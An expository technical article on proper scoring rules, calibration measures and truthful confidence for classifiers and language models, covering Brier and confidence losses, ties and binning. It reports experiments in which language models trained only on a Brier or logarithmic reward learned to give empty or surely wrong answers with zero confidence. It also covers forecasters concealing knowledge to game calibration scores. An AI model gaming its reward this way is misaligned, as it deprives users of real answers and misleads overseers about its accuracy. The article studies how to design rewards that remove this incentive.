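# Truthful confidence from repeated samples: aggregation rules, top answers and ties

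## Confidence, calibration and truthfulness

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely something is to be true. Weather forecasters have long made such forecasts. Classifiers and language models can make them too, often in a reduced form that gives one chosen answer and a reported confidence, which is a number for how sure the model is of that answer. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, answers given with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time. Truthfulness is a property of how forecasts are scored. A measure or a reward is truthful if honest reporting gives the best expected result under it. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while withholding nearly everything he knows, and some popular measures of calibration give him a better score for doing so.

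### One question with four answers

Suppose someone asks a forecaster which of four teams, A, B, C and D, will win a tournament. Given everything the forecaster knows, their chances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which together are the true posterior. The report is whatever four numbers the forecaster gives, and the top answer is the team with the highest number in the report. The report's confidence in that answer is c, and the answer's true probability is q.

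With an honest report, A is the top answer and c = q = 0.4. A report of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has the same top answer and the same q, but c is 0.7, so the forecaster is overconfident.

In the report (0.35, 0.35, 0.2, 0.1), A and B share the highest value, so there is no single top answer until a tie-breaking rule picks one. If the rule picks A, q is 0.4; if it picks B, q is 0.3. The rule therefore changes q, how often the chosen answer is right, but not the stated confidence c, which is 0.35 either way. Under the uniform report, a quarter on each team, all four tie, and q can be as low as 0.1 if the rule picks D. Lu, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts*, settle every such tie by one fixed rule. Anyone who scores top answers needs some tie-breaking rule, because otherwise the score of a tied report is undefined.

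### Many cases, or many draws

A single tournament cannot show whether 0.4 was a good probability for A winning, because 0.4 allows for both a win and a loss. So people use repetition, and they can repeat two quite different things.

One option is to collect n separate questions, each with its own outcome, and score them together. The outcomes add information about the world. If a forecaster says 40 percent on 500 questions and is right on 200 of them, that is evidence that the number can be taken at face value. But pooling averages questions with very different posteriors, an error on one question can cancel an error on another, and a forecaster who understands the arithmetic may gain by shading individual reports.

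The other option is to ask a model the same question m times and collect the m answers, or draws. Language models usually sample their answers with some randomness, so ten runs of the tournament question might give A seven times and B three times, a vote share of 0.7 for A. This share is calculated without any data on actual outcomes. More draws give a sharper estimate of the model's answer distribution, the probability with which it produces each answer, but even a million draws need not show that A's real chance is 0.4. The questions here are whether a share of draws can serve as a confidence, how to average several probability reports, and which answer distribution scores best under a rule that uses only sampled answers.

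Testing a model's vote shares requires both repeated draws and multiple cases, with m draws on each of n cases. Ten draws on each of 1,000 questions give 10,000 answers but only 1,000 outcomes, and more draws per question don't add outcomes.

### Why a squared penalty favours the honest number

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring schemes pushed weather forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out how a forecast will affect the score is often easier than analysing the weather. He proposed a squared penalty.

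Fix one answer and write z = 1 if it turns out right, z = 0 if not. The Brier loss of the confidence c is (c − z)². Since z is 1 with probability q, the expected loss is

E[(c − z)²] = q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²

= (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) comes from the randomness of the outcome and does not depend on c. The other term is zero when c = q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best, in expectation, by stating the true probability.

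A loss is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the same definition for scores, where higher is better, in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The theory developed soon after Brier's work. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised all proper rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Savage built part of the foundations of subjective probability on them in 1971.

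Squaring matters because a penalty equal to the plain distance |c − z| would favor reports of complete certainty. Its expected value is q(1 − c) + (1 − q)c, a straight line in c, so the best report is always 0 or 1, unless q is exactly one half, when every report does equally well. With q = 0.4, for example, the honest report c = 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.48, while c = 0 has an expected penalty of 0.40.

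For a report over several answers, the Brier loss sums the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the outcome, and the same algebra applies to each answer. The expected loss is the squared distance between the report and the posterior, plus 1 minus the sum of the squared posterior probabilities. In the tournament, 1 minus that sum is 0.70, whatever the forecaster reports.

| Report on A, B, C, D | Squared distance from the posterior | Expected Brier loss |
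|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 (honest) | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 on each (uniform) | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

The overconfident forecaster names the likeliest winner and still does worse than someone who claims no knowledge at all.

Some proper losses don't penalize misstated confidence in the top answer. Classification error assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong top answer and 0 to a right one. In the tournament, every report that puts A on top has an expected loss of 0.6, the lowest possible. Classification error is therefore proper, but an honest forecaster and one who claims certainty in A have the same expected loss.

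### What calibration requires

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the standard illustration of calibration: events to which a forecaster assigns a 30 percent probability should occur 30 percent of the time in the long run. This definition is nearly complete when there are two possible outcomes. With k possible answers, calibration can be defined more or less strictly, and Lu and colleagues set out the three versions that matter here.

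Full calibration requires that, among all cases that received the same k probabilities, each answer occurs with exactly the frequency the report gave it. This is hard to check because few cases share an entire report. Classwise calibration applies to each answer separately. Among cases where the report gave answer B a probability of 0.2, for example, B must occur 20 percent of the time, whatever probabilities the other answers received. Confidence calibration requires only that, among cases with confidence c, the top answer is right a fraction c of the time.

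Full calibration implies both weaker properties, but neither implies full calibration. Suppose the tournament's posterior holds in every case and the forecaster reports (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3), which swaps the chances of B and D. The top answer, A, wins 40 percent of the time, so confidence calibration holds. But B, which the forecaster put at 0.1, wins 30 percent of the time, so classwise calibration fails.

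A forecaster can be classwise calibrated without being fully calibrated. Suppose it gives two reports equally often for the answers A, B, C and D, (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3), and the true posteriors are (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3) respectively. Averaged over both reports, A is correct 40 percent of the time and B 20 percent, as reported, and the probabilities for C and D are right in both cases, so the forecaster is classwise calibrated. It isn't fully calibrated, because A's true probability is 0.5 whenever it gives the first report.

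Confidence calibration is the only one of these three definitions that anyone can check when a model outputs just one answer and one number. It also allows the most error in the rest of the model's report.

### Calibrated and uninformative

A forecaster who reports the true posterior in every case is fully calibrated. Dawid proved the related result that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. But a calibrated forecaster does not necessarily report the true posterior. The simplest counterexample is the base-rate forecaster, who always reports the event's overall frequency.

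In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained on three of the ten days. A forecaster who says "30 percent" every time is calibrated on this set, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Brier's score, summed over rain and no rain, runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. The constant forecast scores 0.42, the best any constant can do on these ten days, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. Brier concluded that good agreement between stated and observed frequencies does not show that forecasts are useful, since one must also know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

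Calibration measures can favour the less informative of two forecasts, so reporting accuracy next to them is not enough. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a block of fair coin flips, then a block of events certain not to happen, then a block of events certain to happen. The example uses the expected calibration error, which groups cases by the reported number and averages the gap between that number and the observed frequency in each group, weighted by group size.

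Suppose each block has 100 cases and 54 of the flips come up "yes". An honest forecaster says 1/2 for the flips, 0 for the events he knows will not happen, and 1 for those he knows will. His forecasts for the certain cases are perfect, but the group at 1/2 is off by 0.04, so his overall calibration error is about 0.013. A strategic forecaster who has seen the flips also says 1/2 on eight of the events he knows will not happen. Now 54 of the 108 cases at 1/2 are "yes", so his calibration error is exactly zero, even though he concealed what he knew about eight events. His total Brier loss is higher, at 27 compared with 25 for the honest forecaster.

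Strategic forecasting can beat honest forecasting outside contrived examples too. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), which first stated truthfulness as a formal requirement on calibration measures, shows this for the smooth calibration error, a variant that doesn't jump when a report changes slightly. For any sequence of n independent events with probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, honest forecasting has a total error of at least the order of √n, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of log n.

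A forecaster can correct for past luck only if he sees earlier outcomes before making later reports. He can't do this in a batch, where all the reports are in before any outcome arrives, but reporting the base rate still works. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that under every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing all the reports in a batch with their average never raises the error, whatever the outcomes. For the expected calibration error, this is because overshoots and undershoots that counted separately are now in one group and cancel. Qiao and Zhao (2025) found in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that a forecaster can similarly gain by exaggerating his uncertainty under U-Calibration, a measure meant to give guarantees to people who act on forecasts.

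The Brier loss cannot replace calibration measures because it can stay above zero even for an honest forecaster. An honest forecaster of fair coins has a Brier loss of 0.25 per flip, however many flips there are, because of the q(1 − q) term. A calibration measure should shrink towards zero for a calibrated forecaster as cases accumulate and stay above zero for a miscalibrated one. Whether a measure can do this and also be exactly truthful depends on the setting. Hartline and colleagues showed that it can for batches of yes-or-no cases, but Gokul and colleagues proved that it cannot when outcomes arrive between reports. Their intuition uses n coin flips followed by n events that are certain to happen. Very rarely, every flip comes up "no", and an honest forecaster's n reports of 1/2 then look badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps reporting 1/2 for the certain events, exactly half of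 the events given that forecast happen. A measure that rewards calibrated-looking records and ignores their order must give this dishonest record a better score. The full proof drops the assumption about order. The guaranteed gain from such misreporting is exponentially small in the number of cases, which is why nearly truthful measures remain possible.

### Incentives for a model without aims

The language of incentives fits a doctor who knows that someone will grade her risk estimates, but it fits a neural network less obviously, since the argument doesn't require the network to want a good score. Hartline and colleagues interpret the truthfulness of an error measure in two ways. In the game-theoretic interpretation, a person who tries to minimise the measure will state her real beliefs. In the machine-learning interpretation, the predictor that outputs the true probabilities has the lowest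 expected error, so the measure helps people choosing among predictors find that one.

For a model, "incentive" is shorthand for what training and checkpoint selection favour. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, and developers keep the checkpoint with the best score. If the score improves when reported confidence moves towards the base rate, the resulting model will tend to report confidence closer to the base rate, without anything in the system acting strategically.

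An example from Hartline and colleagues shows how much can depend on the choice of calibration measure. The true probabilities of a batch of yes-or-no events are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. One model reports them exactly, and the other always reports 0.5. The first model's reports are all different, so the expected calibration error compares each of them with a single outcome of 0 or 1 and comes to about 0.48. Grouping nearby reports into bins reduces this figure but does not remove the bias. On 400 cases, the constant model's error averages about 0.02, so a developer who selects on this measure will reject the model that reports the true probabilities.

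The Brier loss ranks the two models correctly in expectation, but the margin is small, at 0.241 against 0.250 for the constant model. On 400 cases, that gap is about twice its standard error. On 50 cases, the constant model would score better by chance roughly one time in four.

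## Scoring one answer together with its confidence

A forecaster who gives a single answer must choose which answer to name and how much confidence to state. An honest forecaster names the most likely answer and states its true probability. The Brier loss rewards stating the true probability of whichever answer is named, but used alone it gives the forecaster a reason to name a bad answer.

### Naming a sure loser

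In the tournament example, the four teams' chances of winning are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected Brier loss of a confidence c is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the chance that the answer is right. When the answer is fixed, the second term is constant. A forecaster who chooses the answer also chooses q, so he can lower that term by naming an answer that is more predictably right or wrong. If he reports his confidence honestly, his expected loss is 0.24 for naming A but only 0.09 for naming D, the weakest team. If he names a team that isn't in the tournament and reports a confidence of 0, his loss is 0. A forecaster who always does this is also perfectly calibrated, since none of his zero-confidence answers is right.

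Language models can learn this trick. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-rewarded outputs more likely. They started with a model that answered 63 percent of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then trained it further, rewarding it only for a low Brier loss on its stated confidence. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy, Brier loss and calibration error were all zero.

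### The confidence loss

The remedy is to pay for correct answers as well. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as before, the confidence loss is

−z + (c − z)².

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this loss its name in *Calibration without Ground Truth*. They credit the loss to Damani and colleagues, who use its negative as a reward. Adding 1 to every score would turn the first term into a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer without changing any comparison.

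The expected value follows from the Brier calculation:

E[−z + (c − z)²] = −q + (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

= (c − q)² − q².

For any answer, the best confidence is c = q, which makes the first term zero. The remaining term, −q², is lowest for the answer with the highest q. So the forecaster does best by naming the most likely answer and stating its true probability.

| Answer named, with honest confidence | q | Brier loss alone | Confidence loss |
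|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| A team not in the tournament | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns of losses rank the answers in opposite orders. Misstating confidence still raises the expected loss under the new rule. A forecaster who names A with a confidence of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, which is worse than naming B with a truthful confidence of 0.3.

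The two parts of the score don't conflict. Since z is 0 or 1, z² equals z, and the loss simplifies to c² − 2cz. The forecaster loses c² whether or not he is right, and gains 2c if he is right. For any positive c, he therefore does best by naming the likeliest answer, even if he is badly overconfident.

### How much weight accuracy needs

It may look like luck that a weight of exactly 1 on accuracy works. Suppose the loss is −wz + (c − z)² instead. With honest confidence its expected value is (1 − w)q − q². Now compare two answers with probabilities q₁ > q₂. The loss of the likelier answer minus that of the other is

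(q₁ − q₂)(1 − w − q₁ − q₂).

The first factor is positive, so the likelier answer has the lower loss only if q₁ + q₂ > 1 − w.

Suppose w = 0.5 and two answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.4, less than w. The expected loss is 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06 for the better answer and 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 for the worse one, so the worse answer scores better. An answer that is certain to be wrong scores better still, with a loss of 0. At this weight, a forecaster should make a serious attempt only when his best answer has more than an even chance of being right.

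With w = 1, the condition becomes q₁ + q₂ > 0, which always holds when one answer is more likely than the other, regardless of the number of possible answers. A larger weight is also safe.

A weight w below 1 can work when the answers come from a short fixed list. If there are only two answers and the forecaster must name one of them, their probabilities sum to 1, so any positive w is enough. With k ≥ 3 answers, the hardest case has k − 1 answers that are almost equally likely and one that is impossible, and w has to exceed 1 − 1/(k − 1), which is two thirds for four teams. But a language model writing free text can always produce an answer that is surely wrong, and the number of plausible answers has no fixed limit, so 1 is the sensible minimum.

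### Why the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score is the other familiar strictly proper loss. It equals −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. It works well for eliciting a probability, but Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed weight on accuracy makes it a safe replacement for the Brier term.

The condition is that, at any stated confidence p, the scoring rule's loss for a right answer can exceed its loss for a wrong answer by at most the weight w. Under the Brier loss, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. Under the logarithmic score, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. So for any weight, there are probabilities low enough that raising the chance of being right raises the expected loss.

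With w = 1 and natural logarithms, an honest attempt scores higher on average than a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 only if the attempt has at least about a 65 percent chance of being correct. Raising w to 5 lowers that threshold to just under 2 percent. On a four-option question, the best answer always has at least a 25 percent chance, so a weight of 2.3 is enough. Every fixed weight fails when the chance is low enough, but this matters mainly for open questions, where even the best available answer can be very unlikely to be correct.

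Damani and colleagues built a toy task to test whether a model learns to exploit the loophole during training. Each problem has five options with unknown probabilities. The model sees between zero and five past draws, then names the option it expects next and states its confidence. The prompt also allows it to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it is really unsure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 such problems under each reward. The model trained with the Brier version picked the right option 34.4 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. The model trained with the logarithmic version answered −1 on nearly every problem, which gave it an accuracy of 0 and a perfect calibration score.

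The same substitution did much less damage on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5 percent and calibration error 0.07 with the logarithmic score, compared with 62.1 percent and 0.03 with the Brier loss. Under the 65 percent threshold, the model should have given up on many of those questions, but it didn't. Damani and colleagues suspect that the collapse depends on the data and model size. The proof identifies the policy with the best expected reward, but training can stop well short of it. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone already using a logarithmic reward, but it isn't a good reason to start using one.

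### Ties, and what a loss can elicit

Suppose the true chances are 0.35, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1. Naming A with a confidence of 0.35 and naming B with a confidence of 0.35 both have an expected confidence loss of −0.1225, and every other report does worse. Tossing a coin between the two is equally good. The thing being elicited is therefore a set of acceptable reports, which contains one pair for each top answer, and Kong and colleagues define it that way. The loss is strictly proper in the sense that any report outside the set has a higher expected loss. The scorer needs no tie-breaking rule here, because the forecaster has already named one answer. (A forecaster who is unsure which answers are tied faces a harder choice, which comes up again with full reports scored only on their top answer.)

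In elicitation theory, a property is a feature of a probability distribution, such as its mean or its most likely outcome. A loss elicits a property if, for every distribution, reporting the property's true value minimises the expected loss. A property is elicitable if some loss elicits it. *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2019) gives the top answer as an example of an elicitable property, since classification error elicits it.

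The top answer's probability is not elicitable on its own. It fails a test that Frongillo and Kash (2015) attribute to Osband in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*. Because expected loss is linear in the probabilities, a report that is best under two distributions must also be best under any mixture of them. Suppose two teams' chances of winning are (0.6, 0.4) under one distribution and (0.4, 0.6) under another. The top probability is 0.6 in both, but in an equal mixture each team's chance is 0.5, so the correct report is 0.5. No loss function can have its lowest expected value at 0.6 for both original distributions and at 0.5 for their mixture.

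Asking for the answer as well as the confidence removes the conflict. The honest reports are now "A, 0.6" and "B, 0.6", which differ, so they need not agree on the mixture. Ten years before anyone trained a language model on this reward, Frongillo and Kash showed that the pair is elicitable and constructed losses for the general problem of eliciting a choice together with its expected payoff. The confidence loss, in its betting form c² − 2cz, fits their construction.

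The result also shows that two reports are enough to elicit the top probability among k outcomes if the scorer may judge them jointly. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham proposed in 2008 to measure how hard a property is to elicit by the number of reports it takes when each report must be elicitable by itself. Frongillo and Kash point out that, by this measure, the top probability takes k − 1 reports, which amounts to asking for the whole distribution.

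Lambert and Shoham (2009) studied the case in which a forecaster must select exactly one of several given answers, as in a multiple-choice exam, and the payment depends on the answer selected and on what happens. They found necessary and sufficient conditions, which have a geometric form, for payments that make truthful selection optimal. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) illustrates the geometry with a forecast of sun, rain or snow. Every possible belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty of one kind of weather. Asking which kind is most likely divides the triangle into three regions, one around each corner. Sun and rain are equally likely along the line between their regions, and all three kinds tie at the centre.

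Ties are thus the boundaries between answer regions, where more than one answer must be accepted. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) gives the example of the uniform distribution, under which every answer is a top answer. The boundaries must be straight because expected payments are linear in the probabilities. According to *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), a question with finitely many answers is elicitable if and only if its regions form a power diagram. In such a diagram, each answer has a reference point, and a belief belongs to the answer whose point is nearest after a fixed adjustment for each answer.

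One popular training reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". A forecaster should then answer only if its best answer has more than a 50 percent chance of being right. The reward therefore elicits which answer, if any, passes 50 percent, but not by how much, because a forecaster with a 55 percent chance behaves the same as one with a 95 percent chance. Damani and colleagues trained a model with this reward and then asked it for its confidence in its answers. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1 percent, the same as with the confidence loss, but its calibration error was 0.31, about ten times as high.

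### Training on correctness and confidence together

The main experiment by Damani and colleagues compares two rewards. One rewards only correct answers, which is the usual practice in training models to reason. The other, the joint reward, is the negative of the confidence loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. The paragraphs included both of those needed for the answer in a third of the questions, one in another third and neither in the rest, so that the model would have good reason to doubt some of its answers. Under the joint reward, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A second run used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, and further runs repeated the HotpotQA training with other models. The calibration errors below are calculated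 with ten bins.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, joint reward | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

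Accuracy barely changed, as the theory predicts when the same answer is best under both parts of the reward. Calibration improved in every run, though by much less for Qwen3-8B.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the joint reward rather than the accompanying instructions to reason about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to the Qwen2.5-7B model trained only for correctness, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the uncertainty analysis from the jointly trained model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

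A calibration error of 0.03 is not impressive by itself, since a model that always stated 62 percent confidence would do at least as well. The Brier loss is more informative. That constant model would have a loss of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the jointly trained model and 0.37 for the correctness-only model. Most of the drop from 0.37 to 0.21 therefore comes from removing blanket overconfidence, and a smaller part comes from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the jointly trained model gave the right one higher confidence about 69 percent of the time, while the correctness-only model did so 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

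Training a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right also reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA, to 0.07. On mathematics, the second model matched the joint reward's error of 0.10 and separated right answers from wrong ones better. But this method takes more compute, because it requires training and running two large models.

On six other datasets, the model trained jointly on HotpotQA had an average calibration error of 0.21. That is still large, but lower than the 0.46 after correctness-only training and the 0.40 before any training. On one of these datasets, CommonsenseQA, which contains everyday reasoning questions, the correctness-only model looked well calibrated by coincidence. Its confidence is between 85 and 100 percent on almost everything, and every method got about 90 percent of those questions right.

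Sampling the model several times on one question gives another check. If only one answer can be right, its confidences in the different answers should add up to at most 1. On HotpotQA, the jointly trained model's sums clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, so the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers, though less so than the correctness-only model.

### Scoring the confidence after the answer is fixed

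The accuracy term is needed only because the forecaster can change the answer to get a better score, which a trainer can also prevent directly. Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence, leaving the reasoning and the answer out of the training signal, and the collapse disappeared. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent and the calibration error was 0.08.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, build their method on this separation. The model first answers the question. It then has to write a confidence from a fixed list, such as the whole percentages from 0 to 100, and before it writes one it assigns a probability to each entry. Call the probability of writing the confidence i/N by the name πᵢ, where N is 100 for percentages. The tokenised Brier score is the Brier loss averaged over what the model might write:

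Σ πᵢ (z − i/N)².

The expected loss is Σ πᵢ (i/N − q)² + q(1 − q). This is linear in the πᵢ, so the model minimizes it by putting all its probability on the entry nearest to q. If the answer has a 66.7 percent chance of being right, the model should write "67%". Writing "0%" a third of the time and "100%" otherwise would give the right average but a much higher loss. When q is exactly halfway between two entries, both are optimal, which is another tie on a boundary.

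Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, using one answer per question. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral and from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen. Averaged over HotpotQA and four other datasets, it fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen.

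Training the confidence can also make the answers better or worse, because it changes parameters that the model uses to answer. This loss doesn't reward worse answers, but it doesn't prevent them. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 36.2 to 33.2 percent. Ministral lost almost six points on StrategyQA, a set of questions with unstated reasoning steps, and gained more than five on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

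A proper loss determines only where the optimum lies, as Qwen's remaining error of 0.42 illustrates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the architecture and how the optimisation proceeds.

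## Measuring calibration over a batch of cases

Damani and colleagues calculated calibration error by sorting answers into ten bins. Binning is the usual way to avoid comparing each distinct report with a single outcome, but it leaves the forecaster with an incentive to misreport. For batches of independent events, a small change to the formula removes that incentive.

Take a batch of n yes-or-no events with independent outcomes. Event i has true probability pᵢ, the forecaster reports rᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. (Questions with more than two answers add a difficulty of their own, because the forecaster then also chooses which answer gets scored.) The scorer sorts the cases into b bins by their reports, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For bin j, let

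Sⱼ = Σ (rᵢ − yᵢ), summed over the cases in the bin.

This is the number of events that the forecaster expected to happen in the bin, minus the number that did. The binned calibration error with absolute differences is

(|S₁| + … + |S_b|) / n.

Comparing the average report with the observed frequency in each bin, and weighting the gaps by bin size, gives the same number.

### Why the honest forecaster scores worse

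In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider n events whose true probabilities are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. An honest forecaster reports these probabilities, and a lazy one reports 1/2 every time.

Without bins, each honest report is in a group of its own. For an event with probability p, the expected gap between the report and the outcome is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which averages about 1/3 over the batch, however many cases there are. The lazy forecaster's reports are all in one group. His error is the gap between 1/2 and the share of all events that happened, and this gap is of order 1/√n.

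With b bins of equal width, each bin holds n/b of the honest reports. Sⱼ is then mostly due to chance and is typically of order √(n/b). Adding b sums of this size and dividing by n gives an error of order √(b/n). The lazy forecaster's reports still all fall in one bin, so his error is still of order 1/√n. Binning makes the honest forecaster's error shrink as cases accumulate, but that error remains roughly √b times the lazy forecaster's however large the batch.

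On 400 cases with ten bins, the honest forecaster's calibration error averages about 0.05 and the lazy forecaster's about 0.016. A forecaster who always says 0.52 is miscalibrated but averages 0.023, which is lower than the honest forecaster's error. The binned error therefore does not rank forecasters by how well calibrated they are, and Hartline and colleagues observe the same of the unbinned error.

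### Squared errors without division by bin size

Squaring the gaps does not make this measure truthful, even though a squared penalty made honesty optimal for a single case. The usual squared version squares the average gap in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of the cases, so a bin with nⱼ cases contributes Sⱼ²/(n·nⱼ). This would be truthful if the scorer assigned cases to bins by list position before seeing any reports. But the bins depend on the reports, so a forecaster can change the bins by changing his reports. In the example with ten bins, the honest forecaster's expected error is about 10/(6n), while that of the lazy forecaster, who puts every case in one bin, is about 1/(6n).

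Hartline and colleagues solve this by not dividing by nⱼ. Their unnormalised binned squared error is

(S₁² + … + S_b²) / n².

The bins may depend on the reports in any way, and may be random, but they must not depend on the outcomes. Under that condition, honest reporting has the lowest expected error for every batch size.

To prove this, fix the reports. Because the bins don't depend on the outcomes, this fixes the bins as well (if they are random, fix one way of drawing them), and only the outcomes are left to chance. For any random quantity, the expected square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. The mean of Sⱼ is Σ (rᵢ − pᵢ) over the bin, which is the forecaster's bias there. Since the reports are now constants, the variance of Sⱼ is the variance of the number of events in the bin that happen. Variances of independent events add up, and a single event has variance pᵢ(1 −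 pᵢ). So

E[Sⱼ²] = (Σ (rᵢ − pᵢ))² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

with both sums over the cases in bin j. Now add up the bins and divide by n². Every case is in exactly one bin, so the variances add up to the same total however the scorer drew the bins:

E[error] = (1/n²) Σⱼ (bias in bin j)² + (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where the last sum runs over all n cases. The bias term is never negative, and it is zero for honest reports. The variance term doesn't depend on the reports at all. With random bins, the equation holds for each way of drawing them and therefore also on average, which completes the proof.

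An honest forecaster thus has an expected error equal to the sum of p(1 − p) divided by n². Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, this is never more than 1/(4n). The proof also shows that dividing by nⱼ would make the variance term grow with the number of bins that the forecaster's reports fill, so he could reduce it by filling fewer bins.

| Expected error on 400 cases with probabilities 1/400, 2/400, …, 1 | Honest reports | Always 1/2 |
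|---|---|---|
| Absolute differences, no bins | 0.33 | 0.016 |
| Absolute differences, ten bins | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| Squared, divided by bin size, ten bins | 0.0042 | 0.00042 |
| Squared, not divided by bin size, ten bins | 0.00042 | 0.00042 |

In the last row, the lazy forecaster does slightly worse, but the difference is smaller than the rounding. The true probabilities in this batch average almost exactly 1/2, so his reports have almost no bias. A calibration measure has to give calibrated reports a low error even if they are uninformative, so hiding what he knows barely raises his error.

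The lazy forecaster, who reports the same probability for every case, loses more when the cases are a random sample. Suppose each event's probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average probability then varies from batch to batch, and the average honest report varies with it, while a constant report doesn't. The expected errors are 1/(6n) for the honest forecaster and 1/(4n) for the lazy one. Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that when cases are randomly sampled and a forecaster's report on each case depends only on that case, the true probability is the unique best report.

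### Ties in sorting

A sorting routine can violate the condition that bins must not depend on outcomes. Many scorers use quantile bins, sorting the cases by report and cutting the list into bins of equal size. If many reports are equal, a cut can fall between tied cases, and their order then determines which bin each one enters.

Suppose a forecaster says 1/2 for n fair coin flips, and exactly half come up heads. The scorer uses two bins, and the program orders tied cases by outcome. The lower bin then contains n/2 tails, so S₁ = n/4, and the upper bin contains n/2 heads, so S₂ = −n/4. The error is

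(n²/16 + n²/16) / n² = 1/8,

however many flips there are, for a forecaster who was honest and whose record is perfectly calibrated. If the program had ordered the ties at random, the same batch would have averaged 1/(8(n − 1)). Averaged over all the ways the coins could have landed, the expected error is 1/(4n), as the formula requires. For 400 flips, that is 0.0006 instead of 0.125.

This mistake is easy to make. Python, for instance, sorts pairs of report and outcome by outcome when the reports are equal. A data file that lists all the positive cases first has the same effect if the sort keeps tied rows in their original order. The forecaster can avoid the penalty by adding a tiny random amount to each report so that no two are equal, so honest reporting is no longer optimal. Hartline and colleagues break ties uniformly at random. The proof would also hold if the order were chosen before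 anyone knew the outcomes.

### How many bins it takes to detect miscalibration

A truthful measure can still fail to detect miscalibration. With a single bin, the squared error is the squared difference between the average report and the overall frequency. A forecaster who says 0.9 for half of a batch of fair coins and 0.1 for the other half has an average report of 0.5, so he gets the same score as an honest forecaster who says 0.5 for every coin.

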